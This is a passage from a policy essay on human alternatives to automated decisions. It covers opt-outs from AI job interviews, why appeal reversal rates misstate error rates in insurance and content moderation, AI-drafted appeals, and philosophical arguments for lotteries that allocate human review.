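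If applicants and the employer both know which interviewer is more accurate, no applicant wants to be seen choosing the other one. In the example, everyone can end up with the accurate interviewer, so the employer learns nothing from the choice and goes back to hiring only applicants with high marks. That means hiring 600 strong applicants and 50 weak ones. Chicago Booth describes the gains to employers and strong applicants in this case as slight. They are larger in the example because its two interviewers differ so much in accuracy.

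| How the employer treats the choice | Strong applicants hired | Weak applicants hired | Value to the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No choice, random assignment | 525 | 100 | 325 |
| Ignores it | 555 | 120 | 315 |
| Uses it, and applicants don't know | 630 | 75 | 480 |
| Uses it, and applicants know | 600 | 50 | 500 |

The value counts 1 for each strong hire and subtracts 2 for each weak one.

Weak applicants do worse in the last two rows than under random assignment. Random assignment gives half of them the inaccurate interviewer, and the employer can't infer anything about them from which interviewer they got. When applicants choose for themselves, weak ones either pick the inaccurate interviewer, which suggests that they are weak, or face the accurate one, who is more likely to spot them. A rule meant to give applicants more control can therefore leave the weakest with fewer jobs.

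Weak applicants may or may not deserve protection here, since an employer may reasonably want to avoid hiring people who can't do the work. But "weak" in the model means weak at what the employer measures, and a person may want a human for reasons unrelated to ability, such as a speech impairment that a voice agent handles badly. An employer that infers low ability from the choice will misjudge that person.

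The field data support the model only in part. Applicants who chose the AI did score lower, averaging 3.14 out of 6 in English against 3.37 for those who chose a human, and 47.5 out of 100 in analytical skills against 49.8. But the gaps were small, and the employer could see the test scores anyway. When Jabarian and Henkel compared people who had chosen an interviewer with people randomly assigned the same type of interviewer, three of the four differences were no longer statistically significant after adjustment for other factors.

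Weaker applicants also probably didn't choose the AI to hide their weaknesses. In HCL Review's preliminary estimates, the AI assessed language skills about as accurately as humans did and analytical skills more accurately, so choosing it wasn't an obvious way to hide them. Convenience explains the choice at least as well.

The raw figures also do not show the extra hiring that the model predicts when an employer ignores the choice. Subtracting the other two groups' offers from the total leaves 1,236 offers for the choice group, or 9.2 per cent of its applications. At the other groups' offer rates, a mix of 78 per cent AI and 22 per cent human interviews would have produced about 9.5 per cent, and the difference could be due to chance. The claims about who gains and loses rest mainly on the model.

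In the Philippines, an employer that took this choice into account would have favoured people who asked for a human, because they scored higher. Elsewhere, employers could favour people who didn't ask for one. Evidence from another market suggests that employers do react to such choices. *When “Signals” Boomerang* examines a freelance platform that let workers offer clients a guarantee. Clients penalised workers who offered one, and those workers did perform worse on average. If such a penalty helps employers choose better, competition between them won't remove it.

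### Hiding the choice from the person who decides

The obvious protection is to hide the choice from whoever makes the decision. The Philippine firm did this in its remote interviews. Recruiters knew whether an AI or a human had conducted the interview, but not whether the applicant had asked for that interviewer. At the recruitment centres, recruiters knew what applicants had chosen because they had asked them directly.

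The firm could hide applicants' choices from recruiters only because it was also assigning interviewers at random. Among remote applicants, about 21 per cent of those due an AI interview had chosen one, and about 15 per cent of those due a human interview had chosen that. A recruiter who saw an AI transcript therefore had little reason to think the applicant had chosen the AI. If every applicant could choose, the transcript would reveal the choice.

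An employer could still partly conceal who asked for a human interviewer by also assigning one to a random share of the applicants who express no preference. Everyone who asked for a human would get one, but a human interview would no longer prove that the applicant had asked for it. The employer would have to pay for the additional interviews.

An applicant's choice of human review is harder to conceal when the reviewer also makes the decision, as in a true opt-out, because the reviewer may know why they were given the file. An employer can still keep the choice from managers at later stages and leave it out of the personnel record, but the employer has to trust the reviewer or check their decisions by comparing results for similar applicants in the human and automated tracks.

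In Jabarian and Reshidi's model, employers also have a reason to consider an applicant's choice of interviewer, because an employer that ignores it does worse than one that offers no choice. Software can also infer the choice from indirect evidence, such as the time of the interview, without anyone intending it. Chicago Booth suggests that policymakers may need to limit how employers use such data or require them to assign interviewers arbitrarily. Arbitrary assignment protects weaker applicants by removing the opt-out.

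People may also change their behaviour merely because they think someone is watching. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 remote workers to sort images with help from AI recommendations. When an evaluator who could influence their next contract could see whether they had followed the recommendations, they followed them less often and their work got worse. Applicants who fear a penalty may likewise avoid the option they want, even if the employer would not hold it against them. Hiding the choice therefore helps only if applicants believe it is hidden.

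Another solution is to give everyone both interviews. Chicago Booth reports that this did best overall in simulations, and HCL Review gives preliminary estimates of about 7 per cent more job offers and 24 per cent fewer involuntary departures. Applicants don't have to reveal anything by choosing an interviewer, but the employer pays for two interviews per applicant, and a person who objects to the AI still has to talk to it.

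### Leaving instead of opting out

People who dislike an automated process and have no alternative can withdraw. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) measured how many applicants do so when an employer replaces a live interview with an asynchronous one. In an asynchronous interview, applicants record answers to set questions with no interviewer present. The researchers advertised real jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators in the United States and randomly assigned 3,296 applicants to different next steps.

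| Next step | Applicants | Share who completed it |
|---|---|---|
| Click a link to confirm interest | 667 | 85% |
| Live interview on Zoom | 94 | 68% |
| Asynchronous interview | 2,535 | 40% |

Asynchronous interviews cut continuation by 53 per cent compared with no interview. But clicking a link takes almost no effort, so the live interview is a fairer comparison. It lost far fewer people, even though applicants had to book a time. The live-interview group had only 94 people, but the gap of 28 percentage points is too large to be due to chance.

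Well-qualified applicants also dropped out. Among those with a college degree, 67 per cent completed the live interview and 41 per cent completed the asynchronous one. Women were about five percentage points less likely than men to complete an asynchronous interview, although both groups were equally likely to confirm their interest when there was no interview.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about automated decisions. Avery and colleagues told some applicants that AI would evaluate their recordings and others that humans would. Completion was three percentage points lower with AI, a difference that could be due to chance. Applicants dropped out mostly because of the recording itself. In a separate experiment with 606 people interested in such jobs, the researchers traced this effect to beliefs that the process is unfair and that the employer invites more candidates to asynchronous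 interviews, making success less likely. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), a survey experiment, similarly found that people who considered an employer's use of AI less legitimate were more inclined to withdraw.

The Philippine applicants, by contrast, mostly preferred the AI. It conversed with them, answered their questions, and was often the quicker way to get an interview. They were also applying for different jobs in a different country, so the two results do not conflict.

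An employer that counts only opt-out requests can miss applicants who withdrew because of the software. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants object to the software, 60 of them withdraw when they read the notice, and 20 of the remaining 40 ask for a human. The employer sees that about 2 per cent of the 940 who stayed opted out, and may conclude that hardly anyone objects. To find out how many people leave because of the software, it could vary the notice at random and compare how many continue, as Avery and colleagues did with interviews.

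Some of those who leave, or who ask for a human, might have done better with the software. Avery and colleagues had both professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool score the completed interviews. The AI gave women higher scores than the recruiters did, and the share of women on a shortlist based on its scores was over ten percentage points higher. Its scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting applicants' careers a year later. A woman who chose a human evaluator hoping for fairer treatment could have lowered her chances. An employer with results like these could publish them alongside the notice, so that applicants can see how people like them have fared on each track before they choose.

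## Appealing to a human after the decision

Only people the software refused have a reason to appeal. The applicant who scored 66 is one of them, but she will appeal only if she knows she can and thinks it is worth the trouble.

Roughly, a person appeals if p × V > C, where p is their estimated chance of winning, V is what they would gain and C is the money, time and stress of appealing, valued in pounds. Suppose C is £50. Someone who has lost a £2,000 benefit and thinks they have a 10 per cent chance of winning expects to gain £200, so they appeal. Someone whose insurer refused a £40 prescription and who thinks they have an 80 per cent chance expects to gain only £32 and does not appeal, so the reviewer sees only the weaker of the two cases.

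### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

Suppose two agencies each refuse 10,000 claims. Agency A wrongly refuses 1,000 of them and agency B 3,000. Agency A explains its refusals clearly, so people can usually tell whether they have a case. Twenty per cent of the people it wrongly refused appeal, compared with 1 per cent of those it rightly refused. Agency B's letters are so vague that 4 per cent of the people it wrongly refused appeal, compared with 3 per cent of those it rightly refused. Both agencies use the reviewer from the earlier break-even example, who corrects 60 per cent of wrong decisions and overturns 10 per cent of right ones.

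| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Appeals against wrong refusals | 200 | 120 |
| Appeals against right refusals | 90 | 210 |
| Refusals the reviewer reverses | 129 | 93 |
| Reversal rate | 44% | 28% |
| Wrong refusals that stand | 880 | 2,928 |

Agency B makes three times as many mistakes as agency A but has a lower reversal rate. Using agency A's 44 per cent reversal rate as its error rate would overstate the true figure of 10 per cent more than fourfold.

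The number of reversals is more informative than the reversal rate, as Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) argue in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta. Each reversal is a decision the organisation accepts was wrong, so dividing the number of reversals by the total number of decisions gives a minimum error rate, regardless of who chose to appeal. If few people appeal, this minimum will be further below the true error rate, but never above it.

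In their example, a platform removes a million posts, aims to get no more than 3 per cent wrong, and reverses 47,000 removals on appeal. At least 4.7 per cent of the removals were wrong, so the platform missed its target. That conclusion holds unless more than 36 per cent of the reversals were themselves mistakes or favours. However, a small number of reversals does not show that a platform met its target. For agencies A and B, the minimum error rate is about 1 per cent, which is correct but not very useful.

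The method also requires the reviewer to apply the same standard to the same evidence. If someone wins an appeal because they sent in a missing document, the original decision may have been correct on the information available. A reviewer who misapplies the rules in the same way as the software will uphold its mistakes.

### Take-up in American health insurance

American insurers often require prior authorization, which means a doctor must get the insurer's approval before a treatment. Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run for people entitled to Medicare, denied 4.1 million requests for approval in full or in part in 2024, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the denials, and the insurers overturned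 80.7 per cent of the appealed denials, at least in part.

Insurers therefore reversed about 9 per cent of all denials on appeal and upheld about 2 per cent. Nobody reviewed the rest, so on these figures alone, the share of all denials that a reviewer would have overturned could be anywhere from 9 to 98 per cent.

The share of denials that people appealed rose from 7.5 per cent in 2019 to 11.5 per cent in 2024, while the reversal rate stayed above 80 per cent every year. The rate should have dropped if the additional appeals had been much weaker, so many people with good cases were probably not appealing in 2019, and many may still not be. But insurers may have changed what they deny, and KFF notes that some of the original requests may have lacked the necessary paperwork.

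KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 the largest insurers overturned 67 per cent of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47 per cent in privately managed Medicaid plans for people on low incomes, and 43 per cent in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. The new Medicare Advantage figure covers fewer insurers than the earlier figure of 80.7 per cent, leaves out urgent requests and weights each insurer by its enrolment, so it doesn't show that the rate fell.

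People appeal far less often when an insurer refuses to pay for treatment they have already had. Marketplace insurers denied about 85 million in-network claims in 2024, and patients appealed roughly 0.3 per cent of those denials, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026). Insurers upheld 66 per cent of the appealed denials. The low appeal rate is less worrying than it looks because a quarter of the recorded reasons for denial were administrative, such as a duplicate claim or missing information, and a provider can sometimes fix the problem by filing a new claim.

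None of these figures separates denials by software from denials by people. A lawsuit against UnitedHealth Group concerns the role of nH Predict, an algorithm used in connection with care after a hospital stay. According to *Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct* (Zachary, 2026), the plaintiffs allege that patients who appealed won more than 90 per cent of the time. Even if that is right, the figure covers only the denials that somebody appealed.

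### Take-up on social media platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets users challenge a social media platform's decision to remove or restrict a post, suspend an account, or leave up something they reported. Platforms may not decide these complaints solely by automated means. In the law's first two years, users challenged 165 million decisions in this way and platforms reversed 30 per cent of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a blog analysis of the platforms' own reports, Maynard finds a reversal rate of 39.1 per cent for the second half of 2025.

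Platforms must also report the precision of their automated moderation, the share of removals that were correct under the platform's own rules. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects these figures for the same six months. The table converts precision into an error rate and lists it beside Maynard's figures for complaints.

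| | TikTok | YouTube |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints decided | 15.4 million | 7.0 million |
| Reversal rate | 46.2% | 9.6% |
| Self-reported error rate of automated removals | 2.4% | 13.7% for users' posts, 3.7% for adverts |
| First decisions that were fully automated | 91% | Its two sets of records disagree |

By its own account, TikTok makes fewer wrong removals than YouTube, yet it reverses its original decision in nearly five times as large a share of the complaints it decides. These real data show the same pattern as agencies A and B, although one company's reviewers may also be more generous than the other's.

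TikTok received complaints equal to about 6 per cent of the 259 million actions in its transparency report, or 9 per cent of the 169 million in the EU's public database. The two counts should match, but Trujillo and colleagues found inconsistencies at all eight platforms they examined. Facebook and Instagram, for example, reported extensive automation in one source and no fully automated decisions in the other.

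TikTok's figures also allow a test of the minimum error rate. Its 7.1 million reversals were 2.8 per cent of the actions in its report, slightly more than the 2.4 per cent it says were wrong. TikTok's precision figure could still be correct, because some complaints came from people who wanted a post taken down, and some reversals may relate to decisions from before July. The figures are consistent if more than about 13 per cent of the reversals were not wrongful removals from the six months the report covers. Agarwal and colleagues recommend checking for this kind of mismatch before blaming the moderation.

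TikTok decided about 84,000 complaints a day. The published totals do not show how much time a person spent on each one.

Users can also take a dispute to an independent body, but few do. Maynard counts 14,989 such disputes in those six months, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided internally. The platforms lost 85.5 per cent of the disputes that reached a decision, which seems to show that their own reviewers are far too lenient towards them.

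Records from one of these bodies suggest another explanation. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers more than 10,200 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026, of which 88 per cent went against the platform. But in most of them the platform never supplied the disputed material, so the centre found for the user by default. When its staff could see the material, they disagreed with the platform 59 per cent of the time.

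A win by default may have little effect, because the centre's decisions do not bind the platforms. The centre could review the relevant material in fewer than 150 of the more than 5,000 eligible disputes over suspended accounts. It disagreed with the platform in about a third of the disputes it could review.

### Who appeals

Many people do not know they have a right to appeal. In a 2023 survey that KFF cites, only 40 per cent of insured adults believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert. The figure was 58 per cent for people with Medicare and 34 per cent for people with marketplace plans. Only one in ten insured adults who had recently had a problem with their insurance had filed a formal appeal.

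The stakes, and who bears them, also seem to matter. In traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, the 2022 figures for prior authorization differ sharply between services.

| Service | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Non-emergency ambulance transport | 19.6% | 26.3% |
| Certain hospital outpatient services | 6.6% | 22.2% |
| Certain medical equipment and supplies | 1.5% | 63.9% |

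Appeals over equipment were the rarest and by far the most successful. One possible reason for the difference is that an ambulance company could lose a lot of income when a patient who needs regular trips is denied, so it appeals even when its chances are modest. KFF reports the figures but not who filed the appeals, so this is only a guess.

Money and confidence probably also affect who appeals. The Psyche essay on complaints against machines discusses the International Baccalaureate, which cancelled its exams in 2020 and estimated grades for 175,000 students partly from data on their schools. If such estimates favour wealthy schools, the essay argues, a right of appeal could make the bias worse. Well-off families would be better able to contest low grades, and nobody would contest a grade that was too high. Some of those families would also persuade a reviewer to raise a grade that was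 correct. The essay gives no data on who appealed.

A simpler form should lead more people to appeal, but a one-button appeal gives the reviewer no information that the software lacked. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* reports that the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta's appeals process does not let users explain themselves or attach evidence. Meta denies breaking the law.

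Automatic referral spares patients a second appeal. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. Marketplace patients have to request an independent review, and only about 4 per cent of those who lost their first appeal did so in 2024. The US health department's inspector general has suggested that automatic referral may make Medicare Advantage insurers review first appeals more carefully. KFF says this may help explain why they overturn more denials than insurers in the other two markets, though the markets differ in many other ways. Automatic referral doesn't help the large majority of patients who never file a first appeal.

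### What jobseekers think an appeal is worth

People may want a right of appeal for reasons other than correcting mistakes. Chuyao Wang, Patrick Sturgis and Daniel de Kadt tested this in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (September 2026). In their conjoint experiment, 1,919 US jobseekers each saw eight pairs of hiring systems whose features varied at random, and picked the system in each pair that they would rather have evaluate them.

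The systems differed in who decided, the share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10, 20 or 30 per cent), and whether they offered an explanation, an opt-out, an appeal to a human and an independent bias audit. Each feature varied independently, so the researchers could estimate how much each one raised the chance that people chose a system.

| Change to the system | Increase in the chance of being chosen, in percentage points |
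|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A human makes the final decision | 27.2 |
| Appeal | 15.6 |
| Opt-out | 12.9 |
| Explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

If jobseekers wanted an appeal only to correct mistakes, they should value it more when the software makes more mistakes. In the table, each percentage point off the wrongful rejection rate was worth about 1.4 points of choice. An appeal that corrected half of all wrongful rejections would therefore be worth about 7 points when the software wrongly rejects 10 per cent of qualified applicants, and about 21 points when it rejects 30 per cent.

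The value of an appeal hardly changed as wrongful rejections rose from 10 to 30 per cent. An ordinary statistical test could not show this, because failing to find a difference may only mean that the data are too noisy. The researchers therefore used an equivalence test, which assumes a meaningful difference and checks whether the data rule it out. Before looking at the data, they decided that a change of up to 5 points in either direction would be too small to matter. A feature passed if the 90 per cent confidence interval for the change lay entirely within those limits. An interval from −2 to +4 would pass, while one from −6 to +8 would not, even though both include zero.

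Appeal, opt-out and bias audit all passed, and appeal and opt-out would have passed with limits of 3 points. Human involvement did not pass. It was worth 28.5 points at the lowest error rate and 23.9 at the highest. If its value came from correcting errors, it should have risen with the error rate, but the drop was not significant under a different statistical model.

So an appeal seems to have some value to people apart from the errors it corrects, perhaps because it treats them as worth listening to. But the descriptions said only that an appeal was available, so participants may instead have assumed that an employer with terrible software would also run a terrible appeals process. They may also have taken the offer as a sign that the software was better than its stated error rate. The lowest error rate tested was one wrongful rejection in ten, so the experiment can't show how much people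 would care about appeals against nearly perfect software.

Participants also did not have to fill in a form, wait two months or risk annoying an employer, and they had to choose one of the two systems even if they disliked both. Their answers therefore do not predict how many would appeal. People can value a right they never use, as they value fire insurance, so the low rate of appeals in health insurance does not contradict the experiment.

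Participants preferred a human who decides on every application, with suggestions from AI, to a human who decides only among those the AI has passed, but by just 3 points. Under the second arrangement, no human would ever read the application that scored 66. The small gap suggests that participants did not think hard about which cases a human would see.

### Human judgment only on appeal

Some scholars propose letting software make every initial decision in areas of medicine such as the allocation of donor organs and fertility treatment, with human experts hearing only appeals. Like appeal courts, the experts would handle only a fraction of the cases. They could consider moral questions, or facts about a patient that are hard to put into numbers.

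Appeals work well at agency A because wrongly refused claimants are more likely to appeal than rightly refused ones. If the reviewer examined all 10,000 refusals, they would correct 600 wrong ones but overturn 900 right ones, leaving more errors than before. If they review only the appeals, they correct 120 wrong refusals and overturn 9 right ones.

Agency B would do much worse with appeals than with a full review. Reviewing all its refusals would correct 1,800 wrong ones and overturn 700 right ones, while appeals correct 72 and wrongly overturn 21. Its software makes enough mistakes for a full review to be worthwhile, and its claimants can't tell whether they have a good case. An organisation considering this design therefore needs to know its error rate among people who don't appeal, which it can't learn from appeals.

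Appeals also leave wrongful approvals in place, even those that harm other people. In organ allocation, a successful appeal moves one patient up the list and moves down others who take no part in the appeal. Reviewers would need to consider the other patients' interests too, or organs would tend to go to the patients with the most persistent doctors.

### When AI writes the appeal

In *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials*, published in Time magazine, Semuels (2026) tells patients that insurers use AI to deny care and that patients can use it to contest those denials. A language model can explain a denial, find the relevant policy wording and draft a letter in minutes. This reduces C, the cost of appealing. If C falls from £50 to £5, the person who lost a £40 prescription and has an 80 per cent chance of winning has a reason to appeal. So does someone with a 5 per cent chance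 of winning £200.

Suppose that at agency A, AI tools raise the share of people who appeal from 20 to 60 per cent among those wrongly refused and from 1 to 20 per cent among those rightly refused. The reviewer then gets 2,400 appeals instead of 290. They correct 360 wrong refusals instead of 120, but wrongly overturn 180 right ones instead of 9, so total errors fall only from 889 to 820. If 40 per cent of rightly refused people appealed, the reviewer would wrongly overturn as many refusals as they corrected.

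That assumes the reviewer can keep up. If agency A refuses 10,000 claims a month and has enough staff for 290 appeals, its queue grows by more than 2,000 a month. People who need the money soon may give up, which leaves the reviewers with those who can wait. If the agency tells its reviewers to hurry instead, they will probably accept more of the software's mistakes.

Nobody seems to have measured how much AI-written appeals have lengthened real queues. Appeals Centre Europe received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025, but during that year it also began accepting disputes about Instagram and suspended accounts. It attributes the March peak to strong engagement from user groups. Its decisions took 65 days on average.

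An organisation could charge a fee for appeals, which would deter weak cases but also people with little money. The DSA targets repeat offenders instead. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025), a paper on online advertising, explains that platforms should stop processing complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones. Maynard counts 1.65 million suspensions for this reason in the second half of 2025, 1.52 million of them at YouTube. But this approach does little if a million people each file one weak appeal.

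Software could also read the appeals. If it can only grant them, it shortens the queue, and a human still reads every appeal it doesn't grant. If it can also reject them, the appeal becomes another automated decision. According to KFF, some US states have begun to pass laws to make sure a human is involved when an insurer denies a claim. Another way to deal with a long queue is to draw lots among the people who appeal.

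One clear benefit of easy appeals is that they make an organisation's mistakes harder to miss. At agency A, the reviewer would confirm three times as many wrong refusals as before, so the minimum error rate would be much closer to the true one. The agency would also have a reason to improve the software, because the reviewer would spend more time on people it had wrongly refused.

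## A lottery for access to a human reviewer

An organisation with more appeals than its reviewers can handle could use a lottery to choose which ones they review. No organisation seems to have documented doing this for automated decisions. *The right to human decision* describes three forms of that right, none of which involves a lottery. The arguments for such a lottery come mostly from moral philosophy, and the closest practical experience comes from lotteries for other scarce things.

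### How the draw would work

Agency A, from the example of AI-written appeals, refuses 10,000 claims a month, 1,000 of them wrongly. Of the 2,400 people who appeal, 600 were wrongly refused. Suppose the agency has hired more staff and can now review 400 appeals a month.

The agency announces the 400 places and a closing date. Each person gets one entry, however many forms they or their software send in. After the closing date, a computer picks 400 people at random, and a reviewer examines each case. Everyone else keeps the automated decision. The agency publishes the odds, here one in six, and lets an outside auditor check the draw, because a losing entrant cannot tell whether it was fair.

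The agency also has to decide whether people who lose can enter again. If they all stay in the pool and 2,400 new people join each month, the odds fall to one in 11 in the second month and one in 61 by the twelfth. Even if the agency promised that nobody is ever finally turned away, people would soon have little chance of being picked in any given month.

A lottery can give some people a better chance than others. Suppose 800 of the 2,400 people have lost more than £1,000, and the agency wants them to have twice the chance of the rest. It can give them a 25 per cent chance and everyone else 12.5 per cent, which fills 200 places from each group. Handing out extra tickets is simpler but less exact, because a second winning ticket is useless to someone who has already won. If each ticket had an independent 20 per cent chance, a person with four tickets would have a 59 per cent chance of winning,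 not 80.

### Who should be in the draw

The agency could draw from all 10,000 refusals instead of only the appeals. This would reach people who don't know they can appeal or can't face the paperwork, but reviewers would spend most of their time on decisions that were right. The table uses the same reviewer as before, who corrects 60 per cent of wrong decisions and overturns 10 per cent of right ones. It also includes a clerk who skims the appeals and picks 400, half of which are against wrong refusals.

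| How the agency fills 400 places | Wrong refusals reviewed | Wrong refusals corrected | Right refusals overturned | Effect on total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw among everyone refused | 40 | 24 | 36 | 12 more |
| Draw among people who appealed | 100 | 60 | 30 | 30 fewer |
| Clerk picks promising appeals | 200 | 120 | 20 | 100 fewer |

Drawing lots among everyone refused adds errors because only a tenth of the refusals are wrong, below this reviewer's break-even rate of one in seven. Drawing only from the appeals reduces errors because a quarter of those are against wrong refusals. The clerk does much better than either lottery. An agency that has good evidence about which appeals are strong loses accuracy if it ignores that evidence and draws lots.

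The clerk is imaginary, though. A real one would need time to read 2,400 appeals, and might favour people who write well or resemble the clerk. A draw makes most sense for the appeals that remain after any sorting the agency can do reliably.

First come, first served is the usual alternative to a lottery. If strong and weak appeals arrive equally fast, it corrects as many errors as a lottery does. But it favours people with free time, a paid adviser or software that files an appeal within seconds of the refusal. An appeal fee would shut out some people who have strong cases but little money. Saunders (2008), in *The equality of lotteries*, argues that when people have equal claims, a lottery is better than an auction because it excludes unjust influences. The same objection applies to a fee and to a queue that people can pay someone to join for them.

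### Broome's argument for giving everyone a chance

The main philosophical argument for such lotteries comes from John Broome's theory of fairness, published in the 1980s and 1990s. Broome holds that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. A person has a claim to something when a reason for giving it to them is also a duty owed to them. Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly* gives the examples of children's claim to their parents' attention and students' claim to proper teaching.

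This is easy to apply to money. In *Fairness* (2005), Brad Hooker imagines a man who has agreed to pay Jack £400 and Jill £800 but has only £600. He should pay Jack £200 and Jill £400.

Some goods can't be divided. *Dividing the indivisible* (Wintein and Heilmann, 2017) illustrates Broome's view of fairness with Ann and Bonny, who will both die without a kidney transplant, when there is only one kidney. Ann would gain 25 years of life and Bonny 20. Giving Ann the kidney would do the most good, but both women need it to survive, so on Broome's view their claims are equally strong. Destroying the kidney would be perfectly fair in his sense, because it would treat them equally, but it would be a great waste. A lottery is a compromise because it gives both women the same chance, although it still treats them unequally in the end by giving only one of them the kidney.

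By the same reasoning, agency A would be perfectly fair to the 2,400 people who appealed if it reviewed none of their cases. But it would leave in place 60 wrong refusals that it could have corrected. A draw would correct them and give everyone the same chance of a review. Broome thinks the benefit of handing out the good has to outweigh the unfairness of the unequal result, so his theory doesn't always recommend a lottery.

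On Piller's reading, Broome argues that equal chances matter because giving them is one way of treating people equally, whatever those chances are worth to the people who receive them. Piller therefore says that critics misread Broome when they object that a chance is worth nothing to the people who lose.

A more practical difficulty with a lottery is that a reviewer's time, unlike a kidney, can be divided. Hooker accepts lotteries between people with equal claims only when they can't share the good or the proceeds of selling it. If a full review takes an hour, agency A's 400 reviews amount to 400 hours, or ten minutes for each of the 2,400 people. In ten minutes, a reviewer might spot a misread payslip but could not telephone an employer or go through a disputed work history. Giving everyone ten minutes is fairer if most mistakes can be spotted that quickly. If most need a longer investigation,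 reviewers would probably just confirm the automated decisions, and 400 full reviews awarded by lot would do more good.

### Vredenburgh's case against cut-offs

Vredenburgh (2025), in *Fairness and randomness in decision-making*, applies Broome's theory to the cut-off scores that turn a prediction into a decision. If a lender's minimum credit score is 620, some people who score 619 will be just as creditworthy as some who score 621. Computer scientists had already objected to this arbitrariness. Vredenburgh adds that even when the scores are accurate, a cut-off is unfair if people below it have some claim to the good, because it gives them no chance of receiving it. A cut-off also treats everyone above it alike, even if some have much stronger claims.

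She proposes a weighted lottery, in which each person's chance is proportional to the strength of their claim. The woman who scored 66 in the hiring example would then have a slightly smaller chance than someone who scored 70, instead of no chance. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning* (2024) also uses Broome to argue for randomness in such decisions. *Fair by chance* (2026) similarly proposes that each patient's chance of receiving a therapy should match the probability score an algorithm gives her. The paper accepts that, as a result, the therapy may not go to the patients who would respond best.

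Vredenburgh argues that a qualified person has a claim, against employers as a group, to some job or other. Published selection criteria can strengthen this claim, because they commit the employer to hiring someone who meets them.

Her argument depends on the effect of many decisions. Losing once to a stronger candidate is easy to accept, but under systemic rejection a person just below the line loses every time. The criteria are also partly arbitrary, since a different and equally reasonable set would have favoured other people. Someone who can never win under one set of rules, and might have done well under another, has a serious complaint. If the employer gives everyone an equal chance, people who meet the published criteria also have a complaint, because they relied on those criteria. She favours weighted chances because they respect both complaints.

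Vredenburgh discusses lotteries for the job or loan itself. A lottery for a human reviewer is more modest and avoids one of the problems she considers. If an orchestra gave every hopeful a small chance of a job, and the hopefuls greatly outnumbered the trained musicians, it would end up hiring people who can't play. With a lottery for auditions, it would spend some time hearing people who can't play but could still hire good players. If the woman who scored 66 won such a lottery, a recruiter would consider her application but could still reject it.

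### Whether people have a claim to a review

When reviewers look only at refusals and can't make anyone's position worse, everyone who has been refused has a reason to want a review. At agency A, a review gives a wrongly refused person a 60 per cent chance of the benefit and a rightly refused person a 10 per cent chance. All 10,000 would gladly enter a free draw, even though the table shows that the draw would increase the number of errors. Demand for human review is therefore poor evidence that the agency should provide more of it.

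Wanting something doesn't create a claim to it. People who were wrongly refused a benefit have a claim to it, and so to some way of getting the mistake corrected, but people who were rightly refused have no claim to a mistake in their favour. Before the review nobody knows which group a person is in, so the agency can say only that a person's claim is stronger the more likely it is that the software got their case wrong. That suggests weighting the lottery by the likelihood of error, or reviewing the most doubtful cases first, as in selective automation.

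Alternatively, people may have a claim to be heard by another person, whatever the outcome. Piller points out that Broome's theory can't be applied until someone has settled what people have a claim to. If it is a hearing, everyone the software refused has an equal claim, and a lottery with equal chances is the natural way to ration hearings. The survey of US jobseekers gives some support to the idea of a claim to a hearing, since they valued a right of appeal about as much when the software made few mistakes as when it made many. But an agency that only wants people to feel heard could offer everyone a short telephone call with an official instead of holding a lottery.

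So the fairness argument is weakest where the software is very accurate and the reviewers are mediocre. Human review would then do harm on average, and distributing it fairly would be only a weak reason to hold a lottery.

### Like cases that end differently

Suppose two people submit identical claims, the software wrongly refuses both, and one of them wins the draw for a human reviewer. Only the winner gets paid. This is a serious defect for anyone who thinks consistency is the main attraction of software.

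In Broome's theory, the lottery's result is unfair, but the alternatives are worse. Both people would lose if there were no reviews. First come, first served would favor the faster person, and speed is no better a reason than luck for giving someone a review.

The agency can also use the reviews to help people who lost the draw or never entered. If a reviewer finds that the software misread a certain kind of payslip, the agency can search all its refusals for that kind of payslip and correct them. This works for faults in a rule or a data feed, but it won't help someone with an unusual case, where a human reviewer is supposed to be most useful.

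### Strong and urgent claims

Hooker's objection to weighted lotteries is the best known. Suppose one person needs an indivisible dose of medicine to save her life and another needs the same dose to save his little finger. If a life matters about a thousand times as much as a finger, Broome's principle seems to require a lottery that gives him a one in a thousand chance. Hooker finds it absurd to take even that risk with her life, and thinks it completely fair to give her the medicine because her claim is stronger.

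Many philosophers agree with him about such cases, including several who are sympathetic to Broome. Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, keeps much of Broome's theory but argues that the fairness of the outcome always comes first, so a lottery can add to fairness only when the possible outcomes are equally fair. Piller argues that Broome's theory, properly understood, does not recommend a weighted lottery when claims are very unequal, because it could produce too unfair an outcome. But he thinks Hooker's rule is wrong when claims are nearly equal. If one of two colleagues has worked very slightly harder and only one can go home early, a lottery seems fairer to him than automatically sending the harder worker home.

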